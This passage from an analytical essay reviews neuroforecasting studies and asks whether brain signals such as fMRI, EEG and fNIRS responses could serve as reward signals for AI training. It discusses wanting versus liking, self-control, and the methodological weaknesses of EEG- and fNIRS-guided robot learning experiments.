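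The clearest evidence that brain signals can predict behaviour better came from the documentary experiment. Thirty people received $5 each and decided whether to support 36 films that were seeking money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Weeks later, half of the films had reached their funding target. A model based on the participants' ratings and choices forecast these outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, which was not reliably better than chance. A model based on activity in a few brain regions was 59.1% accurate, and adding the ratings and choices to it lowered the accuracy to 56.5%. Activity in the mPFC had helped to predict the participants' own choices, but only activity in the accumbens forecast the Kickstarter outcomes. In a second study, with 32 people and another 36 films, the model based on ratings and choices was 55.8% accurate and the model based on brain activity was 61.1% accurate.

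In 2020, Lester Tong and colleagues reported that accumbens activity at the start of a YouTube clip forecast how often and how long people watched it online, beyond what conventional measures could. Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues had made a tougher comparison in 2015, testing questionnaires, eye tracking, bodily responses, EEG and fMRI on television adverts. fMRI improved the questionnaires' forecasts of the adverts' effect on sales more than any other method did, and activity in the ventral striatum was the best single predictor.

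The restaurant experiment is a counterexample, because people's stated liking also predicted sales. Kislov and colleagues scanned 22 customers of a restaurant chain while they looked at 78 dishes, then obtained a year of sales figures. Activity in the right ventral striatum had a correlation of 0.28 with sales. In separate models, a survey of liking, familiarity and price explained about 12% of the variation in sales, brain activity 8%, and choices in the scanner 4%. Adding brain activity to a model with all the other measures raised the variation explained from 28% to 33%, including the part explained by differences between types of dish.

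| Study | People scanned | Outcome | Region | Did the same people's reports or choices forecast it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berns and Moore | 27 | Song sales over three years | Ventral striatum | No |
| Falk and colleagues, 2012 | About 30 | Calls to a quit line | mPFC | No |
| *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success* | 50 | Response to emails | mPFC | Yes, and brain activity added to them |
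| Genevsky and Knutson | 28 | Success of small loan requests | Nucleus accumbens | Yes, reports of pleasant excitement |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | 30, then 32 | Success of film appeals | Nucleus accumbens | No |
| Kislov and colleagues | 22 | Restaurant sales over a year | Right ventral striatum | Yes |

### Why an early reaction might be widely shared

It seems odd that brain activity could forecast a crowd's choices when the choices it leads to do not. Knutson's group explains this with a sequence of stages. People first have a quick emotional reaction, which involves the accumbens. They then combine it with memories, circumstances and plans, which involves the mPFC, and finally they act. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, write the value of an option to a person as

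value to this person = shared part + individual part

and suggest that the early reaction reflects mostly the shared part. Suppose a photograph of a smiling film-maker gives almost everyone a small lift. One viewer then remembers that she finds documentaries dull, another that his rent is due, and a third that his sister makes films. Their choices depend on both the lift and these private thoughts, while a recording from the first few seconds would contain mostly the lift.

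If the private thoughts vary at random, they cancel out when researchers average over enough people, and choices should forecast about as well as brain activity does. If the sample is unusual, such as a group of only students, the private thoughts may lean in one direction, and adding more students won't help. So the theory predicts that accumbens activity will forecast well for any crowd, but choices only for crowds that resemble the sample.

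To test this, Genevsky and colleagues reused scans from the documentary and video experiments and recruited new online crowds, with 2,956 people judging the films and 992 judging the videos. They compared the quarter of each crowd demographically most like the scanned participants with the quarter least like them. The figures below are the share of variation in the crowd's preferences that each model explained.

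| Crowd | Scanned people's choices | Their brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Films, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% | 27% |

The film results fit the theory well. The video results fit less well, because the participants' choices should have forecast the preferences of similar people but explained almost nothing. The scanned participants could skip a video at any time after the first few seconds, whereas the online crowd watched 15 seconds and said whether they wanted to continue. The participants' choices may therefore have been a poor match for the question the crowd answered.

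Genevsky and colleagues also checked whether different people's brains responded similarly to the same items. For the films, the ICC between people was 0.44 in the accumbens, which was significant, and 0.27 in the mPFC, which was not. For the videos, the ICCs were 0.41 and 0.20. The difference between the two regions is in the expected direction, but the study does not report a direct test of it.

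These ICCs also seem to describe the average of the whole group, since they closely match the formula for a group average. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the ICC for one person's accumbens response to the films is about 0.02. A single reader's signal would then contain almost no information about what other readers would like, so a developer would again have to average over many people or many similar answers.

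These experiments compared the brain activity of about 30 people with the same people's ratings or choices. They did not test a cheaper alternative, which is to collect ratings from hundreds of people recruited to resemble the product's users. If the theory is right, this would remove much of the advantage of brain signals. Scans would then be most valuable when people who resemble the users are hard to recruit.

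### How far to trust the forecasts

The small number of items is a bigger weakness than the number of people scanned, since averaging over 30 people removes a good deal of noise. With 36 films, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant correlation will tend to overstate it. In the documentary experiment, the gap between 52.9% and 59.1% equals about two films out of 36.

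The behavioural baseline in that experiment was also weak. Of the films advertised with a picture of a face, 83% reached their funding target, compared with 50% of those with text and 17% of those with a place. Predicting success for every face, failure for every place and the same outcome for every text picture would have been right for 26 of the 36 films, or 72%. That figure is inflated because the rule was derived from the same films it is tested on. The link between accumbens activity and funding also remained after Genevsky and colleagues adjusted for the type of picture, but a good forecaster would still check obvious features of the appeal before paying for a scanner.

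Genevsky and colleagues chose their brain regions in advance, but they chose which moments of activity to analyse partly by checking when it differed between films that later succeeded and films that failed. This favours moments when the signal matched the outcome by luck. The 2025 study used a fixed window covering the first four seconds of each item, and the accumbens still forecast the crowd's preferences, so the choice of moments probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, that study reanalysed earlier scans, and its online crowds were paid volunteers whose preferences correlated with the real outcomes at only 0.12 for films and 0.24 for videos, neither of which was significant.

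Studies of very similar messages have also found that different brain regions predict behaviour. In Falk's anti-smoking studies, activity in the mPFC predicted responses. In *Neural mechanisms of emotion regulation moderate the predictive value* (2021), activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional reactions, predicted how much the public sought information after seeing graphic anti-smoking messages. Yet in *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, web banners that produced brain patterns typical of negative emotion got fewer clicks. If researchers test five unrelated regions at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

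Knutson's group has suggested that different brain regions forecast sales in different markets, so that insurance sales might follow activity in the insula rather than the accumbens. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers name the region beforehand. Kislov and colleagues tested three definitions of the right ventral striatum. The definition based on their own participants' responses to liked and disliked dishes forecast sales. The two taken from earlier research had weaker correlations with sales, 0.20 and 0.15, and neither was significant. The best result would survive a correction for three tests, but the difference between the definitions suggests that a developer could not assume that a region taken from the literature would work.

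Preregistration, where researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, guards against such choices. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021) included a preregistered replication. In the first experiment, accumbens activity predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, and insula activity predicted when its direction would change. Only the insula result was replicated in the second experiment, which used new people and new shares.

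Selective publication is harder to measure, but evidence from a neighbouring field is concerning. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that linked psychological differences between people to differences between their brains. Of these, 96% reported at least one significant association, but only 2.3% reported a preregistered one. Neuroforecasting may be better or worse, but its failed forecasts are presumably also less likely to be published.

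The best overall estimate comes from *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Cooper, Coronel and colleagues, 2025), which pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI experiments with 572 people. The experiments used 739 messages, including adverts, health campaigns and crowdfunding appeals. Brain activity linked to reward and to thinking about other people correlated with a message's success, both among the people scanned and among larger audiences. Adding brain activity to the participants' own reports also improved forecasts of the larger audiences' responses. Because the team analysed every dataset in the same way, the result depends less on the choices made in each original study. But the data came from the team's own earlier experiments, so this isn't an independent replication.

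The effect was small. The researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that it was d = 0.22 for large audiences. Here d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If every message were either successful or unsuccessful, a random successful message would produce a stronger brain response than a random unsuccessful one about 56% of the time. The effect also varied between types of message, and *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, says researchers can't yet explain why.

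The pooled data also complicate the theory about early reactions. According to Dolan, the activity that still forecast success after the researchers accounted for people's stated opinions was in the network for thinking about other people. That network includes the mPFC, which on Knutson's account should reflect the more private part of a choice. Perhaps people are good at sensing what others will like, and a survey that asks only what they like themselves misses some of that judgement. If so, a developer could try asking raters what other people would think.

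### Why better forecasts need not make better rewards

The outcomes in these studies were mostly purchases, clicks, views, calls and donations. An AI company can record the equivalent behaviour directly, such as which answers users copy, how long they stay and whether they renew a subscription. Brain signals could help predict this behaviour before a product has any users, but they would add little after release, when the company can measure it.

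A brain signal that predicts behaviour well also reproduces whatever is wrong with that behaviour. Suppose someone asks how to invest her savings, and one answer describes a thrilling share tip while another recommends a dull, diversified fund. If most readers click on the tip, a signal that predicts clicks better than ratings do will also be more likely than ratings to score the tip higher, even though it is the worse answer. A reward model trained on that signal would optimise more accurately for engagement. People can also want things they don't enjoy, as in addiction, so even a perfect forecast of what they will go back to would not show what is good for them.

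The timing makes this worse. The forecasts in the 2025 study used the brain response to the first four seconds of a film appeal or video. For a chatbot's answer, the equivalent would be the response to the first sentence or so, before the reader could tell whether the rest was correct. The part of the brain response that generalises to a crowd also leaves out each person's circumstances. Good advice about a divorce depends mostly on those circumstances, whereas they are noise in a forecast for a film appeal.

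The quit-line studies are more encouraging, because many smokers want to stop and would be glad afterwards that they had called. So the signal doesn't always favour the tempting option, and its usefulness depends on the outcome that researchers fit it to. For a reward model, a more relevant outcome would be whether people who followed an answer's advice were still glad of it months later, but researchers didn't try to forecast that in any of these experiments.

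## Does the signal capture what people value on reflection?

People care about some things they will never buy, eat or click on, such as a wetland they don't expect to visit. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) tested whether the brain's value regions also track this kind of value, and found no sign that they do.

### Snacks, activities and environmental policies

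Thirty people lay in a scanner and looked at six snacks, six consumer goods, six daily activities and six environmental proposals, in random order. Each item appeared for two seconds at a time while participants thought about what it was worth to them in dollars or, for an activity, how pleasant it would be. After leaving the scanner, they valued every item again.

| Items | How participants valued them | Real consequences? | Did value regions track the answers? |
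|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | Auction bids | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer goods | Choices between pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Daily activities | A slider from unpleasant to pleasant | No | Yes |
| Environmental proposals | Yes or no to various increases in a utility bill | No | No |

The method for the proposals, contingent valuation, is a survey that asks what people would pay for something that has no market. Governments and courts rely on it because they often have no alternative. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, nobody's purchases could show how much people who would never visit the coast cared about it.

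Value regions also responded less to the proposals than to the snacks, although participants put a much higher price on the proposals. If these regions encoded value on a common scale, they should have responded more to the proposals.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants answered repeated questions consistently, and the proposals activated the brain's attention networks as much as the other items did. Fifteen people also bid on the proposals and chose between them, and their bids correlated with their survey answers (r = 0.55).

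The small number of proposals is a bigger worry. Average price and average vmPFC response correlated at 0.88 across the six snacks, but at 0.34 across the six proposals. With six items in each category, two correlations would differ by that much about one time in five even if the true relationship were the same. Comparing each person's favourite and least favourite item in each category gives better evidence. The difference in vmPFC activity between those two items varied significantly across categories, but only when the analysis included the proposals.

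### Two ways to read the result

Perhaps the survey answers were not valuations. Nobody had to pay, and Daniel Kahneman and colleagues have argued that such answers mostly express attitudes. Someone may say "$40" to show that she cares about otters, without weighing them against other uses of the money. In that case, the brain signal's failure to track her answer is not a flaw in it as a measure of value.

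Alternatively, the answers may have been real valuations that the signal didn't capture. Activity in value regions might depend on what a person expects to use or enjoy, and so miss the value they place on a distant wetland.

The results for daily activities count against the simplest version of the first explanation, because brain activity tracked those ratings even though they had no consequences either. But in two seconds, it is probably easier to feel how pleasant a walk would be than to feel what a policy is worth.

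Khaw and colleagues also suggest more mundane explanations. Value signals may have rescaled to suit the familiar goods in the set, or participants may have used such different strategies that the group average hid them. In 12 people, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), higher up in the frontal lobes, did rise with the survey answers. These people also took slightly longer to answer. This is weak evidence because the team selected them after looking at the data. The team also associates the dmPFC with mental control rather than value. Later work does link the region to value. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues (2019) found that activity patterns there encoded how far apart in value two options were. The code carried over between choices about delay and risk, and between choosing for oneself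 and for someone else. A decoder that covered only the vmPFC might therefore miss valuations that take more thought.

A better experiment would give each participant $50 and donate whatever they gave up to a real conservation project. If vmPFC activity then tracked how much they gave, the lack of real stakes would explain the original result. If it didn't, and participants were still glad months later that they had given the money, the signal would be leaving out something they value.

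### Parks, charities and principles

In 2015, Nik Sawe and Brian Knutson scanned the brains of 20 people who were deciding whether to donate money to protect parks from threats such as development, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scientists see how the brain makes environmental decisions*. The environmental magazine Ensia reports that donations came out of the participants' own payment. Famous parks such as Yosemite activated the nucleus accumbens, but NPCA, an American parks charity, says the good feelings linked to this activity didn't seem to make people more likely to donate. A better predictor of donations was activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to disgust, when people thought about what might happen to the land. A reward model trained on accumbens activity would learn that people like looking at famous parks, but not that they would pay to protect them.

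Charity experiments offer more support for the idea that the value regions capture what people value on reflection. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* (Brosch and Sander, 2013) reviews several. The striatum responded both when people received money and when they gave it to a cause. It also responded to compulsory, tax-like transfers to charity, though less than to voluntary gifts. In a study of moral dilemmas, activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum tracked the number of lives a choice was expected to save relative to the number lost. So the signal isn't limited to food or personal gain. However, some of the response to giving may lie outside these regions. According to *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, donating also activated areas that a purely monetary reward did not, so a decoder trained on money would miss them.

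These results are ambiguous because giving feels good, and the feeling may have little to do with what the gift achieves. If a donor gets the same warm glow from a useless charity as from an effective one, the striatum's response measures that feeling rather than the good the gift does.

Brosch and Sander also describe their own experiment, in which participants rated how important things like "correcting injustice" were to them and how much they liked activities such as playing tennis. The liking task activated the usual value network, including the vmPFC. The importance task activated the dorsal striatum and a different part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is associated with thinking about oneself. This is one study, and the difference may partly reflect the wording, since the two tasks asked different questions. But it fits the idea that the brain does not represent principles simply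 as very strong likings.

### Wanting and liking

Even for ordinary pleasures, "value" combines "wanting" and liking, which can occur separately. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on attention and behaviour, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They argue that dopamine drives "wanting" but not liking.

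The first evidence came from rats, which, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. These reactions let researchers observe liking without asking the animal to do anything. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum, the animals stopped eating, drinking and pursuing any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats ate more but showed no more signs of enjoyment.

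In a more extreme experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the rats came near a rod that gave painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two encounters. These rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant.

Human evidence also suggests that wanting something is distinct from liking it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, such as compulsive gambling or shopping. Some patients come to crave their medication without liking it more than other patients do. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol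 disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more but liking it about as much as before.

Edmund Rolls disagrees that wanting and liking are so separate. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, he argues that it would have been more efficient for evolution to specify each goal once, so that the same representation makes an animal work for a reward and enjoy it on arrival. He regards the "wanting" in these experiments as a learned tendency to approach cues. His argument explains why wanting and liking usually go together, but the rats without dopamine show that they don't have to. Even if the effect does mostly concern cues, it is still a problem for developers, because text is full of cues, such as a headline that promises something the article never delivers.

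fMRI measures blood oxygen and not dopamine, so activity in the ventral striatum isn't a pure measure of wanting. It may still lean that way. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuitry for liking as a few small "hotspots", much less robust than the large dopamine system. The orbitofrontal cortex may be a better place to look for liking, since its responses to wine and chocolate milk rose and fell with how pleasant people said they were. A developer who wants to reward answers that people are glad to have read, and not just answers they feel compelled to open, would have to show which of the two a recording reflects.

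### When equal choices produce unequal signals

Drug choices offer one test of whether a brain signal exaggerates value. In *Value signals guiding choices for cannabis versus non-drug rewards*, Lawn, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 21 people who smoked cannabis almost daily stay in a research unit for six days. In the scanner, participants chose between money and up to six puffs of cannabis on some days, and between money and up to six snacks on others. The researchers set the sum of money for each person and day to match what three puffs or three snacks were worth to that person, on average about $1.46 for the puffs and $1.34 for the snacks. As intended, participants then took the cannabis about as often as the snacks.

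Activity in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate rose with the strength of people's preference for cannabis, but none of these regions showed the expected signal for snacks. Average vmPFC activity fell as the preference for snacks grew stronger.

Lawn and colleagues take this as tentative support for the theory that heavy drug use disrupts the brain's valuation of other rewards. They had usable scans from only 20 people and no comparison group, so the cause could be something else about these participants or the task. An earlier study of smokers found a similar pattern, with normal signals for cigarettes but not for shop vouchers. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on these scans would have learned a good deal about how participants valued cannabis but roughly the opposite of the truth about how they valued snacks, even though their button presses were accurate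 about both.

### Taste, health and self-control

Dieters provide a cleaner test because they have a considered goal and a temptation that conflicts with it. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters as they chose between foods they had rated for taste and health. A later paper, *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, explains that successful dieters weighed both qualities when they chose. Their vmPFC activity also reflected both. In dieters who failed to control themselves, it reflected taste but not health.

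A simple model shows what this means for training:

signal = taste + w × health

Suppose a doughnut scores 5 for taste and 0 for health, and an apple scores 3 for taste and 4 for health. The doughnut's total value is 5 whatever weight, w, a dieter gives to health. The apple's is 7 for a dieter with w = 1 but only 3 for a dieter with w = 0. Both dieters may sincerely say that they want to eat well. The signal tracks the preference that will determine the choice, which for the second dieter is not the one they endorse.

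Self-control seems to involve the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), a region towards the top and side of the frontal lobes. According to *Food Decision-Making*, a review, the dlPFC adjusts the value signal in the vmPFC when dieters turn down something tasty but unhealthy. But *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* describes cases where vmPFC activity still reflected tastiness although the person's goal called for something else, while the dlPFC appeared to represent the value that fitted the goal. In those cases, someone could choose an apple over a doughnut and still produce a vmPFC signal that favoured the doughnut.

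Still, the value regions can respond to health. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* reports overlapping areas where activity rose with both health and taste ratings. In 2011, Hare's group found that directing people's attention to health changed their vmPFC signals and improved their choices. So w is not fixed, and a developer could try to raise it by having readers think about what matters before they read. The signal would then depend on the developer's instructions, as ratings do.

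### The heroin argument

Imagine a man who has never taken heroin and is determined not to. If he took it, his reward circuits would presumably respond strongly. A reward model trained on that response would give heroin a very high score, despite his wish to avoid it. In terms of the actor and critic described earlier, his critic would assign a high value to an outcome that his actor has learned to avoid. His values also include what he knows about addiction and the habits he has built on that knowledge, which are not stored in the circuit that responds to the drug.

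One reply is that a critic can also evaluate outcomes a person only imagines. If the man thinks about debt and withdrawal, his value signal for taking heroin may well be negative. This seems right, but it means the same brain would produce opposite value signals for heroin during the high and during sober reflection, so someone has to decide which recording to train on.

The factual premise is also less certain than it sounds. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) discusses studies in which heroin made long-term users euphoric without any detectable release of dopamine in the striatum. It also notes that the method is insensitive, that those users were on methadone, and that other opioids did release dopamine in people who were not dependent. Many fMRI studies also show that reminders of opioids activate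 the nucleus accumbens in users. The argument still holds if "reward circuit" means the whole system, including its responses to cues, but it would be a mistake to think of heroin simply as maximising dopamine.

### When does a choice count as a mistake?

Economists face the same problem with ordinary choices. The traditional view that people are better off when they get what they choose works badly for someone who chooses a cigarette an hour after vowing to quit. In 2004 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a model of addiction in which cues sometimes trigger drug use against the person's own interests. They still use choice as the main guide to welfare but exclude choices that result from mistakes.

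Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, asks when brain data can help to identify those mistakes. Zhu, a student at University College London, uses a model in which two sets of interests compete:

value that drives the choice = λ × long-run value + (1 − λ) × short-run value

Suppose a cigarette has a long-run value of −6 and a short-run value of +4 for someone who is trying to quit, and her choice depends on a weighted sum, with weight λ on the long-run value and 1 − λ on the short-run value. With λ = 0.5 the total is −1, and she refuses the cigarette. If the smell of smoke lowers λ to 0.3, the total is +1, and she smokes. Brain data might show that the smell lowered λ, but they can't show that she ought to follow the long-run value, because λ only describes how she chooses.

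Zhu therefore sets several conditions. The brain measure must track a specific quantity, such as value or prediction error, across many tasks and people. Researchers must rule out, or at least acknowledge, other models that fit the same data but support a different conclusion. For instance, a strong response to a drug cue might mean that the cue has distorted the person's judgement, or that the drug really is worth more to someone in withdrawal. Anyone who calls one brain state a person's "true" preference must state and defend their standard of welfare.

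These conditions are demanding, but some cases should meet them. A familiar example in this literature is an American in London who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a bus. Nobody concludes that he wanted to be hit, because he was wrong about a fact and would say so himself. Similarly, if brain data showed that a reader never took in the warning in the third paragraph before rating an answer as safe, the reader would accept that as a reason to discount the rating. The data would be evidence about attention, so nobody would need to treat activity in the striatum as a measure of welfare.

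### Why not simply trust what people say?

People's reports of what they value are distorted too. Out of politeness, people praise presents and meals they don't like. More people tell pollsters they voted than official records show, presumably because they like to think of themselves as voters. Someone who rates answers for an AI company may likewise prefer to be seen choosing the thoughtful essay over the funny one.

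People can also be wrong about themselves even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

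These experiments are good evidence against using reports to find out what drives someone's behaviour, but much weaker evidence for overriding people's judgement about what they want. The cocaine users were wrong about which button they preferred, but that doesn't show they would have wanted more cocaine had they known. A brain recording may correct a false report of what caused a choice, but a statement such as "I want to stop" is partly a commitment, and a craving for the drug doesn't make it false.

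The strongest objection to judging the signal by what people value on reflection comes from hedonism, the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure. Hedonists treat a considered preference as only a forecast of what will feel good, and people often forecast badly. But a hedonist would need a signal of liking, summed over a lifetime, and a few seconds of activity in the ventral striatum is far from that.

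Considered judgement seems to be a better guide than the neural signal to what people value on reflection, mainly because it can take the signal into account. A lawyer who learns that nothing about her work has given her any pleasure for a year may decide to leave, or may decide that the work is worth it anyway. In either case she has used the information, whereas the signal can't incorporate her reasons. A considered judgement can still be wrong, and a quick click on one of two answers doesn't qualify as one. Ratings and brain signals are both imperfect substitutes for what a person would say after a week's thought, though giving raters more time and better information can bring their ratings closer to it.

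### Honesty, accuracy and unwelcome advice

Some qualities that people want from an AI system, most obviously accuracy, are hard to detect from any immediate reaction. A reader's valuation depends on what she believes, so if an invented citation convinces her, her brain should respond to it as it would to a real one. A better scanner wouldn't help, because she doesn't know the citation is invented. Raters can be fooled in the same way, but a developer can give them time and sources to check an answer and let them change their ratings. A neural recording from the first reading can't be revised, and a second recording, made after the reader has checked the facts, would mix her valuation of the answer with her annoyance at having been fooled.

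Honesty is even harder to capture with a neural signal. Many people would object to an assistant that told them comforting lies, even if they never found out. They care about honesty itself, not only about what they experience, just as people can value a wetland they never visit. The environmental experiment has weaknesses, but it suggests that value regions may respond very little to things people value in this way. A developer might learn more by asking people directly whether they want to be lied to.

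Readers of unwelcome advice do notice the relevant quality, and they dislike it. Suppose a man asks for comments on his plan for a café, and the answer points out that he will run out of cash in five months. His first reaction will probably be closer to people's response to a mine in Yosemite than to their response to a snack. If he is like the successful dieters, the usefulness of the warning may also raise his vmPFC signal, but if he is like the others, the signal will reflect only his displeasure. None of the experiments described here scanned people as they read such advice. A direct test would record readers' brain activity and their immediate ratings, then compare how well each predicted which answers they were glad of six months later.

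## What has happened when AI systems were guided by brain signals?

Researchers have used brain signals to train robots, game-playing agents, a simulated car and a small language model, and most report an improvement. They recorded the signals with EEG or fNIRS, which measure the ventral striatum poorly or not at all. Most trained their decoders to recognise something other than how much a person valued what they saw.

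A decoder trained on labels that mark when a robot made a mistake estimates the chance of a mistake, even if the viewer found the mistake delightful. The source of the labels therefore largely determines what each experiment measured. Few of the experiments tested whether a source of the same information that was easier to collect would have worked as well.

### Error signals from people watching games and robots

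When people notice a mistake, their own or a machine's, their EEG shows a characteristic response within about half a second. This error-related potential is involuntary, so a person can give feedback just by watching. In 2010 Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues recorded EEG from people watching a robot and used the decoded responses as the robot's reward. Donoso cites this experiment as a precedent for training on brain data. In 2021 Duo Xu and colleagues used error potentials to speed up learning in navigation games. Other teams have tried these signals in grid mazes and with simulated robots.

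In 2002, Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed an influential theory that dopamine prediction errors produce the brain's error response. If the theory is right, an error potential shows that an action turned out worse than the viewer expected. Like any other prediction error, it is then a poor measure of value because it depends on what the viewer expected. This matters little in a maze, where each step leads either towards the exit or away from it, but it matters more for advice or prose, where a reader might prefer one of ten acceptable answers.

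### A robot arm trained on replayed recordings

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used error potentials to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting other objects. The EEG recordings came from an older public dataset of 12 people watching a real robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate p, the probability that a recording contained an error response. They then gave the arm a bonus based on 1 − p, in addition to a basic reward for success and a penalty for collisions.

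Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with this bonus and in none without it. With a detailed reward the researchers wrote by hand, it succeeded in 54%. Kim and colleagues call the 39% and the 54% comparable, and add that the bonus helped even when a person's decoder was mediocre.

However, those 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Suppose the arm knocks over the bottle while the software is replaying a recording of a volunteer watching a correct movement. The decoder detects no error response, and the arm gets a bonus for a collision. If the recordings play in sequence, the bonus is unrelated to what the arm does. If the software instead selects an "error" recording whenever the arm errs, it must already have a way to identify errors, and the EEG adds only noise. Kim and colleagues describe streaming the recordings in time with the simulation, but they give no rule for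 matching them to the arm's actions.

Even if the bonus was unrelated to the arm's behaviour, it could still have caused the improvement, because random bonuses can change how an agent explores. This can help when the basic reward is as rare as it was here. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by replaying the same recordings in a shuffled order, but they report no such control in this study or the follow-up.

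The follow-up, by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same 12 people's recordings and varied how much the signal counted:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

With α = 0.3, the arm's reward for an action falls by 0.09 if the decoder estimates an 80% chance of an error, and rises by 0.09 if it estimates a 20% chance. An estimate of 50% leaves the reward unchanged.

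| Weight α | 0 (no EEG) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 22% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 26% | 14% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a moderate weight speeds up learning, but a heavy one amplifies the noise in the EEG. This is plausible, but the standard deviations ranged from 32 to 45 percentage points, so the ranking of the weights is uncertain. In the earlier study, which used a different bonus formula, the heaviest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best.

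The average number of collisions rose from 2.5 without EEG to 3.0 at α = 0.1 and 3.7 at α = 0.2. These figures don't support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that small and moderate weights reduced collisions. The average was lowest, at 1.9, when α was 0.5, but the arm hardly ever completed the task at that weight. They suggest that it had become overly cautious.

### Decoding an agent's performance with fNIRS

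Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University used fNIRS instead, with a headband that records from the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), they recruited 25 people and used three tasks: a robot that picks up and places a block, a spacecraft landing game, and Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. In some sessions people watched an AI agent perform the task, and in others they did the task themselves.

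People watched agents that began each round by playing well. At a random moment, the software could make an agent play badly for the rest of the round, for example by carrying the block to the wrong place or jerking the arm about. The decoder had to classify the agent's play from the fNIRS recording as good or bad, or, in a harder version, as good, mediocre or very bad.

Santaniello and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the score. The last two columns below are averages over the six combinations of task and role.

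| | Chance | People included in training | A new person | A new person, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Three classes | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The decoder did no better than guessing on people it hadn't been trained on. Santaniello and colleagues report that tuning it on a fifth of a new person's data improved performance by a relative 17% for two classes and 41% for three, though the averages in the table imply about 13% for two classes. The tuned two-class decoder was still only slightly better than chance. A developer who used it would need labelled recordings from every rater and would still get a very weak signal.

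Even the 0.67 may be too high. The decoder classified windows of about five to seven seconds, with a new window starting every second or two. If six-second windows start one second apart, neighbours share five-sixths of their data. Santaniello and colleagues report what share of the data went into training and testing, but not whether they kept neighbouring windows in the same set. If they didn't, the decoder could have done well in the test by recognising stretches of recording it had already seen. Models that predicted the exact size of an agent's errors fitted people in the training data well (R² of about 0.8) but failed with new people. The same overlap could help explain this, but so could real differences between brains.

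Slow drift in the recordings is a related risk. Once an agent started to fail, every later window in that round got a "bad" label, so good and bad labels came in runs. Brain recordings also change gradually for reasons unrelated to the task, and a decoder can learn to tell one stretch of time from another. This happened in a 2017 study by Concetto Spampinato and colleagues, who reported that they could use EEG to decode which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with about 83% accuracy. They had shown all the pictures of each kind in a single block. Ren Li and colleagues later found that accuracy fell to roughly chance when the pictures appeared in random order.

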